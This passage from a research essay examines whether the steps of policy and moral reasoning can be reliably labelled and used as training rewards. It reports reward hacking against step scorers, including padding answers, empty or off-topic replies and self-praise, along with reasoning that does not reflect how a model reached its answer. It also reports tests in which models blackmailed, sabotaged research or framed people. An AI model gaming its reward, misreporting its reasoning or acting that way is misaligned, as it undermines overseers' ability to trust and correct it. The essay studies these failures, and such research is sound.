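The closest evidence on how reliably people could label such steps comes from intelligence analysis, where analysts also draw conclusions from incomplete evidence to inform government decisions. After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress called for standards of good analysis. The resulting directive lists nine "tradecraft" standards, which include explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing clearly and logically.

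In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could apply the official rubric for these standards consistently. The fifteen raters had experience of marking essays and had, or were studying for, research degrees in the arts or humanities. After two hours of training and calibration, each rater used eight criteria to score the same 64 reports answering four invented intelligence problems.

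The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between reports rather than from the raters or chance.

| Raters averaged | Reliability of the total score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Single-rater reliability was close to the agreement between individual experts on the quality of short debate arguments, although the measures differ. One person's score was therefore not dependable, even with a detailed rubric and a calibration session. Averaging several raters' scores helped as much as it did with debate arguments, but the scores here are for whole reports. On the separate criteria, which are closer to what a step label would measure, single-rater reliability was poor to fair.

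Dropping one unsuitable criterion, the standard on visual information, raised the reliability of three raters from 0.61 to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters also complained that they had to give marks for the presence of a feature regardless of how well the writer had handled it. One felt that the rubric rewarded "just putting headings". Another noted that a report could lose marks for explaining a probability badly but not for leaving it unexplained. A step label with this last flaw would discourage a model from showing its reasoning.

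*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, suggests that calibration helps raters agree overall but leaves them divided about logic, which matters most for step labels. The average of three untrained raters had a reliability of 0.29. For other raters, who had first spent 45 minutes agreeing on a score for a practice report, the figure was 0.61, but it comes from only ten reports and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. These raters still disagreed substantially about the description of sources and the use of clear logic. Of the eight criteria, the logic one is the closest to judging whether a step follows.

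A later study got better results by asking people to compare arguments instead of scoring them. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) showed raters two written solutions to the same problem and asked which had the better justification. Six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning agreed with one another 81% of the time, and crowd workers did so 71% of the time. With two options, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.62 and 0.41.

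When one solution had a more accurate answer than the other, the experts preferred it 74% of the time, but only 44% of the time on a probability problem that few teams had solved. The problems all had correct answers, so the experts may sometimes have recognised the right answer and chosen its justification for that reason. They couldn't do that with step 5 of the traffic advice, because it has no correct answer to recognise.

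Reliable ratings could still reward the wrong qualities. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that intelligence agencies adopted their standards of good practice without systematically testing whether they work, and that some may make analysis worse. But according to the National Intelligence University (2024), supporters and many critics agree that the standards improve on what came before, though they are not enough to guarantee good analysis.

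### Why outcomes are a poor substitute

Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, describes two alternatives to checking analysis against standards. One is to ask whether the analysis was accurate, and the other is to ask whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. He finds none of the three methods perfect. The obvious test of accuracy for the congestion charge is to introduce it and see what happens.

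The first problem is that the result for step 3 arrives two years after the charge starts, or not at all if the council rejects the charge.

The second problem is that no one can observe what traffic would have been without the charge. Suppose 100,000 cars a day enter the centre before the charge and 90,000 afterwards. If growth would otherwise have raised the number to 105,000, the charge removed 15,000 cars, or about 14%. If a recession would have cut it to 92,000, the charge removed only 2,000, or about 2%. The traffic counts are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether step 3 was nearly right, as in the first case, or badly wrong, as in the second.

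Good reasoning can also lead to a bad result. If a model correctly gives a policy an 80% chance of success, the policy still has a one in five chance of failing. Failure would be only twice as likely if the true chance of success were 60% (0.4 against 0.2), so one failure is weak evidence that the model was overconfident. Labelling the steps based on that failure would penalise every step of a careful analysis.

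Leaders may also ignore the analysis. Marcoci and colleagues (2018) recount how a US official who had met Curve Ball, an important source on Iraq's supposed biological weapons, questioned the source's credibility. A senior CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said. The decision to go to war therefore doesn't show how good the warning was.

### Scoring forecasts over many cases

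Marcoci and colleagues list the standard reasons for not scoring intelligence forecasts, including that a probability can't be right or wrong, that every question is unique and that scoring costs too much. They agree with Friedman and Zeckhauser that agencies can at least partly overcome these difficulties. The objections weaken when a forecaster makes many predictions.

A common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If the true chance is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of

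p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²

This is lowest when f = p, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. Many cases can also reveal overconfidence that one case can't. If 100 independent events each have an 80% chance, 80 should happen on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If only 60 do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. But outcomes for cities in the same recession are not independent, so 100 of them may provide much less evidence.

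This kind of scoring can test steps 3 and 4 if the model gives a probability, a date and a measurable result. It can test step 2 only indirectly. A forecast that traffic will fall after a charge can succeed because traffic was already falling, even if the model is wrong about what causes delays. Scoring forecasts can't test step 5. A model might accurately forecast that 55% of residents will support the charge, but the poll wouldn't settle whether saving passengers' time justifies the cost to drivers. A good forecasting record is also evidence about the model's predictions in general, not about the reasoning behind any one of them.

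Researchers can avoid the delay by testing models on past policies. For *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy instruments from public records, and people annotated 679 cases for evaluation. A model receives information from before the decision and predicts whether the policy passed, which of 34 types of organisation or group it affected, and whether each one gained or lost. The test uses policies from 2024 onwards to reduce the risk that models memorised the outcomes during training.

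The models also output the mechanism by which a policy works, such as raising costs or reducing competition, and the changes it causes along the way. Le and colleagues don't score these parts because they lack labels for them. A model could therefore get full marks for predicting that US chip export controls would hurt a company while giving the wrong reason. These causal steps are also the part of the analysis that forecasting checks least well.

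### What policy benchmarks score

Recent rubric benchmarks check policy advice in more detail, but they too score finished documents. The most detailed, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), tests military planning with ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. The model writes a brief that defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. A second model grades the brief against pass-or-fail requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all. One requirement for a crisis in Cuba is to recognise the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for possible regime change.

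Across the main group of models, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that called for a planning judgement. Four qualified planners graded a sample of 190 requirements, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.42. Splitting an assessment into small yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement, even among specialists. Adding the grading model as a fifth grader left kappa almost unchanged, at 0.41, so its grades were about as consistent with the planners' grades as those were with one another.

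At least 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, while under 2% involved a statement that the grader identified as incorrect or unsupported. These figures come from a keyword search that left 28% of failures unclassified. Omissions, like the exemption missing from the shorter ambulance answer, are faults in the whole document, so policy analysis would need a check on the document as well as on its steps.

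Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, use rubrics to score AI policies on five dimensions, including competition, national security and civil rights. They aim to show trade-offs without resolving them, which would also be a sensible way to handle step 5. But scoring the dimensions separately doesn't remove disagreement. In their tests, four general models' civil-rights scores for the EU's Digital Markets Act ranged from 29 to 54 out of 100. On antitrust, all four gave it at least 78, while a model calibrated to the rubrics gave it 50.

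Other benchmarks also focus on the finished answer. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 expert-written criteria for long research reports and describes its rubrics as outcome-based. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) had people rate whole recommendations for qualities such as relevance and coherence. Yang and Zhu's *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis* (2026) warns that a high-scoring output may still depart from the reasoning a policy task requires, and calls for evaluation centred on the process.

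None of these benchmarks scores the individual steps of a policy argument, and there appears to be no published scorer trained to do so. The closest step scorer is for data analysis. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) treats a model's reasoning, its action and the result of that action as one step, and gives each step a reward. Such a scorer could check how a model calculated the 12 km/h in step 1 from sensor records. It could also help check the calculations behind steps 2 to 4, but not the assumption that another city's drivers would respond to a £10 charge in the same way.

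## Judging the steps of moral reasoning

Only one premise in the traffic advice was a claim about what matters more, and no evidence could settle it. Moral arguments often turn on such claims. Suppose Nina has her final exams this week and asks her brother Sam whether their father is ill. He is, and he has asked Sam to keep it from her until the exams are over. Should Sam say that their father is fine? A model answers:

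1. Their father is ill, so "He's fine" would be a lie.
2. That it would be a lie counts against saying it.
3. The truth would upset Nina and might lower her marks.
4. Honesty matters more here than a bad week and a few marks.
5. So Sam should tell her the truth.

Many thoughtful people would reject step 5. They might argue that a sick man may choose when his children hear about his illness, and that a few days' delay does Nina little harm. Both sides could have the facts and the logic right and still disagree. Moral philosophy offers at least three accounts of what could make a step correct, and each permits a different label.

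### Derivation from a principle

On the simplest account, a moral step is correct if it follows from a stated principle and the facts, so the label is "valid given the principle". If the principle is "Never lie", step 5 follows from steps 1 and 2 without steps 3 and 4. If the principle is to produce as much happiness as possible, as many utilitarians hold, step 2 fails as written, because on this view a lie is bad only for its effects. The answer then depends on the forecast in step 3 and on effects the model left out, such as Nina's anger if she finds out later.

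The philosopher W. D. Ross held a less rigid view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Ross listed "prima facie duties", types of conduct that are always obligatory in some sense, although a conflicting duty may matter more in a given case. If honesty is one of these duties, step 2 passes. But Ross did not think it useful to look for exceptionless principles about what to do overall, so a labeller has no principle from which to derive step 4, which decides the case.

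Labellers also need to know whether a principle is meant as a standard or a guide. In the encyclopedia's terms, standards explain why acts are right or wrong, while guides are principles people follow day to day. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. Since many utilitarians accept "do not lie" as a guide, a utilitarian labeller could pass step 2 as a guide but fail it as a standard.

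In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) trained models on labels of this kind. They started with 680 scenarios that offered two actions and on which human annotators had disagreed. A language model reasoned through each scenario as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties) and as a virtue ethicist (who judges them by the character they express), and chose an action each time. An and Du then trained a separate small model for each theory, using 119 scenarios in which the chosen action differed between theories. A model earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points.

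They tested the models on 50 new scenarios and scored how well each model's choices fit each of the three theories relative to the others, with the three scores adding up to 1. The utilitarian model's score for its own theory rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological model's from 0.21 to 0.66, while the virtue-ethics model never improved on its initial 0.59. These are the best scores from any point in training, so they somewhat overstate the models' performance.

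The keyword reward does not measure whether a step follows from the theory. An answer with the right action and seven keywords gets all 5 points, even if its reasoning is bad. The action labels are also disputable. In one scenario, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, and the utilitarian label is to kill him. A utilitarian could reply that a general rule of sparing the wounded saves more lives. "Valid given the principle" is a much less strict test for a theory that its supporters apply in different ways than for a rule like "Never lie".

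### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method in which principles have no such priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other in the light of argument and theory. Suppose someone accepts "Never lie" but is sure that it would be right to lie to a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding. To resolve the conflict, this person weakens the principle to "Do not lie except to prevent serious harm". Applying the new principle to Nina's case requires deciding whether lower marks are a serious harm. Someone who thinks they are not, but still feels that Sam may lie for a week, has to revise the principle again or give up the feeling.

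On this account, a step is correct if it fits the reasoner's other judgments and principles after enough reflection. Rawls called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", so no step is final. The "wide" form of the method ideally covers every plausible principle and relevant argument, which Rawls doubted anyone could achieve. A labeller can therefore record only that a step fits everything the answer has considered so far. The label also depends on whose judgments count. An argument that fails to persuade the reasoner has no effect on the equilibrium, so two careful people could reach opposite verdicts about Sam.

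The method is better suited to labelling revisions. A step deserves credit if it identifies a conflict between a principle and a clear case, then revises either the principle or the judgment about the case. A labeller can also check for circular support. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that a background theory needs support other than the judgments that already support the principle. If the model defends honesty on the grounds that families depend on trust, and supports that claim only by assuming that honesty comes first, the labeller can mark the argument as circular without deciding whether Sam should lie.

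### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy would object to turning step 2 into a general rule, even though it looks like the safest moral claim in the answer. Under Dancy's holism about reasons, a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it in one setting and a reason to keep quiet in another. Similarly, the fact that a statement would deceive Nina counts against saying it when she asks about her father, but not during a card game in which bluffing is part of the fun.

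Dancy separates reasons from the conditions that affect them. An enabler lets a consideration count as a reason, an intensifier strengthens it and a defeater removes its force, much as an undercutting defeater does. Under holism, a labeller can mark a step only as "good in this case". The labeller could pass step 2 here but could not copy the label to every other step that says a lie counts against an act.

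Many supporters of this view also deny that any finite formula can turn the reasons in a case into a verdict. If they are right, no fixed rule for combining step scores, such as taking their minimum, product or sum, could reliably rate a moral argument. The philosopher Selim Berker replies that without such a formula, it is hard to explain what it means for a consideration to "count in favour" of an act.

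Dancy concludes that moral thinking does not depend on principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls "at best crutches". Defenders of principles reply that the effects of context may follow rules too. On one reading, Kant thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law. Step 2 could likewise be reworded as "it would deceive someone who has not agreed to be deceived", which counts against the lie to Nina but doesn't apply to the card game. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that some reasons seem never to switch between counting for and counting against an act, such as the fact that it makes a non-rational being suffer.

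Dancy answers that holism would make any true principles "cosmic accidents". His opponents say that whether they would be accidents depends on what goodness is, not on whether context matters. For instance, if being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice, the principle that such pleasures are good is no accident, even though it makes the value of pleasure depend on context.

This dispute affects whether a step scorer could work on new cases. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can judge unfamiliar cases well only if a limited number of considerations matter and their defeaters work in regular ways. Critics think a more modest skill could explain the same success. A scorer doesn't need written rules, but if reasons switched between counting for and against an act with no pattern, labels on old cases wouldn't help it score new ones. In practice, a conditional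 label such as "counts against, unless everyone has agreed to the deception" could satisfy both sides, though they would still disagree about whether anyone could complete the list of conditions.

### What opponents can agree on

People who disagree about step 5 can agree on several faults in the answer. It leaves out what the father wants, although he is ill and made the request. It assumes that Nina has to sit the exams this week, when her university may let her postpone them. It also omits the strongest objection, which is that the news is the father's to give. Finally, if the model would tell Nina to lie if she were in Sam's position, it should be able to give a relevant difference between the two cases.

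A labeller could check all this without taking a side, but the checks are not completely neutral. Deciding who is affected requires deciding who counts, and people disagree about whether animals and future generations do. Dancy's supporters would also be less likely than Kant's to call two different verdicts inconsistent. An answer could be free of all these faults and still reach either conclusion, because none of the checks settles whether honesty outweighs the father's wish and Nina's exams.

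### Scoring moral reasoning against expert criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) applies such checks on a large scale, with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about them. Some dilemmas are everyday ones, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. In others, an AI system makes the decision. The team recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates. One expert wrote the criteria for each dilemma and gave each a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed them.

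The table gives each category's share of the criteria and the average percentage that 14 models from 2025 satisfied. The paper's text sometimes gives lower averages, including 41.5% for combining considerations, but the figures below match the paper's results for individual models.

| What the criteria cover | Share of criteria (%) | Satisfied by models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6 | 52.7 |
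| Reasoning clearly | 13.1 | 53.6 |
| Combining considerations logically | 24.2 | 47.9 |
| Helping with the decision | 16.1 | 50.1 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 7.9 | 81.1 |

The high figure for harmful advice may be partly due to the scoring. A response satisfies a negative criterion by not doing what the criterion describes, so even an empty response would satisfy all the negative criteria.

Pairs of experts independently judged whether three models' responses to 100 dilemmas met each criterion. Their agreement was high for this field, with a kappa of 0.75, but it was agreement on questions such as "Does the response mention the father's wishes?" The kappa does not show whether two experts would choose the same criteria or give them the same weights, which involves much more moral judgement.

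*MoReBench* also doesn't score steps. A language model reads a complete chain of reasoning and decides whether it meets each criterion anywhere. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that could help. A judge model matches each criterion to the step it concerns and rewards that step. In the answer about Nina, the judge would match a criterion about her distress to step 3, but it couldn't match a criterion about the father's wishes to any step, because the answer leaves them out.

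*MoReBench* tested whether its criteria were fair to both sides of a dilemma. In each of 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which the paper presents as evidence that the criteria do not favour one line of reasoning.

The random assignment makes that evidence weak. Even if every set of criteria strongly favoured one of the two conclusions, each group would have argued for the favoured conclusion in about half of the cases, so the two averages would still be nearly equal. A better test would measure the gap between opposite arguments within each case and compare it with the gap between two good arguments for the same conclusion.

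Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute the low scores. They asked models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had. Three leading models' lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' criteria, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. However, lists by four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, so listing relevant considerations seems easy even for models that reason poorly. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing criteria is a different task from organising considerations into a good answer.

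Their other findings are more relevant to labels. They report that 44% of the human rubrics did not meet the benchmark's requirement of generality, and that rewriting them raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. In 100 cases chosen to favour the human experts, the models' lists contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the experts' lists. An expert may therefore have omitted a consideration only because they stopped writing.

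### Training on moral reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) provide the best evidence that reasons are worth supervising. They tested older Claude models in fictional situations where the model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

The team first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining similar opportunities, which reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new examples using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but training on the best version of the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

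A third dataset did at least as well with far less text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant has no opportunity to misbehave. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

These results suggest that a model can learn more from good behaviour with good reasons than from good behaviour alone, which is part of the case for supervising reasoning. But the team did not test step labels, since it mostly trained on whole conversations and did not score individual steps. The models' private reasoning was switched off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation the user sees. The extra instructions and the rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways. Blackmail and sabotage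 are wrong under nearly every moral view, so the tests provide little evidence about cases like Sam's.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, got a less encouraging result when they rewarded the quality of moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and had a small model write eight arguments about each from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model compared the arguments in pairs on logic, rhetoric and how well they dealt with opposing views. Its overall preferences became the reward.

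| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, whichever party that is | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more consistent and more decisive, using "must" and "should" more often, but its judgement did not improve. If told that Sam had betrayed Nina, it would probably accept the accusation and answer firmly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained only one small model, once in each configuration, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

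Their method also shows a limit of formal checking. A logic program confirmed that each dilemma was real, in that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The program could not represent one duty outweighing the other, so the judgement of which mattered more came entirely from the model.

### One view, many views or procedure alone

Researchers could address this disagreement by basing labels on one openly stated view. Kutasov and colleagues do something similar with the constitution, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes that an agent learn both its reasons and its behaviour from a moral judge's feedback. Labels from one source can be more consistent, and if the view is public, critics know what to argue with. But a scorer trained on these labels will tend to mark good arguments from other views as mistaken.

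Another option is to state the moral view in each label and let users choose. *MoReBench* includes 150 examples, each with criteria based on one of five theories. Models scored higher with Kant's theory (65.9%) and utilitarianism (64.8%) than with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0%) or David Gauthier's contractarianism (56.7%), which bases morality on mutually beneficial agreement. Letting users choose a theory would therefore not give them all equally good reasoning.

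Distributional labels would keep more than one view, but a model that maximises its expected reward still learns to give only the majority's answer, as it would for the panel that split 62–38. Distribution-matching methods are meant to avoid this by training a model to give each answer y with a probability proportional to exp(β × r(y)), where r is the reward and β is a setting. With rewards of 0.62 and 0.38, a β of 2 nearly reproduces the panel's split, while a β of 10 gives the majority's answer 92% of the time. Whoever sets β decides how often the model gives the minority's answer, and a user who asks only once may still hear only one side.

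Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, doubt that moral reasoning needs distribution-matching methods. They used the *MoReBench* criteria to reward whole responses. The best reward-maximising method raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.67, while a distribution-matching method reached 0.60. In the examples they plotted, high-scoring moral answers were also more alike than high-scoring mathematics answers.

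That similarity may come from the reward. If every answer about Sam has to mention the same twenty considerations to score well, the answers will look alike even when they reach opposite conclusions. Ranking the methods by average reward also favours those designed to maximise it. The experiment shows that standard training can raise scores on a fixed list of criteria, but it doesn't show that people's moral views are less varied than they seem.

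The remaining option is to label only the procedure, as most of the *MoReBench* criteria do. People who disagree about Sam could accept labels for checking the facts, considering the father and answering objections. But a requirement to weigh trade-offs is already biased against the view that lying is never permissible. Labelling only the procedure also leaves step 4 to the model's existing leaning, which can be strong. Before An and Du trained their model on any one theory, its choices fitted virtue ethics almost three times as well, on their scale, as either of the other two theories.

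## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

The simplest way to use a step scorer is to rank answers that a model has already written. This doesn't change the model, so at worst a flaw in the scorer makes it pick a bad answer from the pool. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the model over hundreds of rounds. If one answer in a hundred scores well only because of such a flaw, ranking will sometimes pick it, but training can make it the model's usual answer, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

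A scorer that ranks answers well can be a poor training signal. *Stop Summation* notes that step scorers had ranked mathematical solutions well, but DeepSeek-R1's developers listed training with them among their unsuccessful attempts.

### The safety case for supervising steps

One reason to train on step scores anyway is safety. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced Lightman and colleagues' results, argues that rewarding each step trains a model directly to produce reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding only the result may reinforce a method that nobody would approve. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss called an alignment tax. In mathematics, step-level supervision improved performance, so the tax was negative. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

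Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, argues more broadly that developers have to judge work on policy, institutional planning and long-range forecasting by its process, because data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to collect. A system that never learns from an outcome measure also has no incentive to game one. Suppose a city rewarded a model when its traffic advice lowered the number of cars counted by street sensors. Advice that sent drivers down streets without sensors would earn a reward. If planners instead rewarded advice that looked sound to them before anyone followed it, that same advice would earn a reward only if they approved of it.

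Ought also expects pressure in the other direction, toward training the whole system on an overall measure of success, because doing so usually improves that measure. The separate parts then stop having a clear meaning of their own.

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a reward reflects the approval of someone who understood the step. In large-scale training, a learned scorer assigns the rewards, so the score becomes another measure that a model can game.

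### How scores rise without better reasoning

Suppose a model answers the ambulance question in three steps, which a scorer rates 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The model could pad the answer with four restatements of the by-law, each scoring 0.95. It could also replace the argument with "Let us consider the by-law carefully", which scores 0.99 because it contains no errors.

| Reward | Original answer | With four restatements | Opening sentence only |
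|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | 2.10 | 5.90 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Adding up step scores favours padding, taking the minimum favours empty sentences, and averaging favours both. Models have found all of these shortcuts in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps, and the model split simple operations into many tiny ones. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step. Gadetsky and colleagues saw models write one correct step and stop. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), the reward was the minimum score from a scorer that looks for the first error. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero, because the model answered every problem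 with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

In law, JPO's length requirement would rule out the empty answer, and LexReward's repetition penalty would discourage the restatements. But a model could still pad its answer with true statements about other by-laws.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a model on a scorer that estimates the chance of success. The score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what the scorer was rewarding, they had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded. Style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the reasoning improved. The small model could solve almost none of these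 competition problems before training, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. A stronger model might do better.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and self-praise among the failures that other teams have reported. To study the problem, Wang and colleagues deliberately biased the reward. One language model scored answers against a rubric, and a second added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model in training learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. With the self-praise bonus, its score on a health benchmark fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bonus raised it to 47.4.

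Exploitation began sooner when the feature had tended to appear in good answers early in training. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it is worrying for ethics. Raters who put honesty first will tend to like the step "Honesty matters more here", and many good arguments in their data will contain it. A model could then learn to state the raters' view whether or not its argument supports it.

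**Steps that do not reflect how the model reached its answer.** *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that answer hard science questions by guessing a result and checking it instead of deriving it. The paper conjectures that training on final answers encourages this, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation, and suggests penalising the guess-and-check process.

That remedy works only if the written steps show how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model answers "no penalty" because most questions about ambulances have that answer, then writes a tidy argument from the statute. A scorer that reads the text can give every step full marks. If training penalises steps that reveal guessing, the model may stop writing such steps but keep guessing. OpenAI's safety argument is much weaker in that case, because people would be endorsing an explanation that had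 little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Changing a fact, as Kang and colleagues did with criminal cases, partly tests whether a model's conclusion depends on it. If the model's answer is still "no penalty" after it is told that the statute has been repealed, that answer probably never depended on the statute.

### What minimum-based credit changes

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the total reward from that step onwards. Suppose an answer contains an opening remark that scores +0.8, then a plan that scores +0.8, then a faulty inference that scores −0.5.

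| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening remark | +0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Plan | +0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Faulty inference | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When step scores are summed, training makes the remark and the plan more likely and the inference less likely, so the model learns to announce an argument without making one. Adding a second safe remark would raise the first remark's credit to 1.9. When the minimum is used instead, every step up to the weakest gets the weakest step's score and later steps get nothing, so extra remarks add no credit.

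*Stop Summation* compared the two rules on mathematics. Training with the sum collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 to about 30. With the minimum, the best version of the model averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on reference answers alone.

Using the minimum step score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around training step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer rates each step using only the text up to that point, so it could not detect that no solution would follow. Step 3 of the ambulance answer poses the same difficulty.

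Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems kept the training stable and raised the average to 53.3. But Gadetsky and colleagues found that rewards for correct answers neither reliably improved the final model nor delayed the hacking. Rahman and colleagues had more success with a scorer that explains its view of each step before judging the whole solution. They used only the final verdict as the reward and imposed strict formatting rules. Their model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on reference answers. Without the formatting rules, the model learned to append an unrelated problem it had already solved, and the scorer gave it full marks for that problem.

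### Why the failures are harder to see without reference answers

All these teams noticed the hacking because they could plot accuracy next to the score. Wang and colleagues describe a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking means that the part of the score due to bias grows while true quality stalls or falls. In mathematics, accuracy on problems with known answers is a good substitute for true quality. In law, policy and ethics, researchers often see only the total score. If the average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the reasoning may have improved by 0.3, or the bias may have grown by 0.3.

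A common substitute is a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot produce this pattern.

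But no gap will appear if both judges share a preference, and language models that rate text often do. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence.

Agreement among a model's own answers is an even weaker substitute. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the majority of its 16 solutions, it did well at first, then learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Reference answers exposed this in mathematics, but in ethics the same agreement could easily look like a settled and well-supported view.

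### Rubrics for whole answers

If step scores are so easy to game, one alternative is to score the whole answer against a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. One question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Its criteria include using the right formula, recommending about 150 units over four hours, and explaining why a full correction would be dangerous. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

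r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 health conversations.

| Training reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating with no guidance | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
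| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Rubrics helped a great deal even without reference answers, but they worked better when the model writing them had one. Some of the judgement has therefore moved to whoever writes the rubric or the reference answer. For a disputed policy question, that person has to decide what a good answer must contain before training starts. One clear advantage over judging every step is that critics can read a rubric and object to it in advance.

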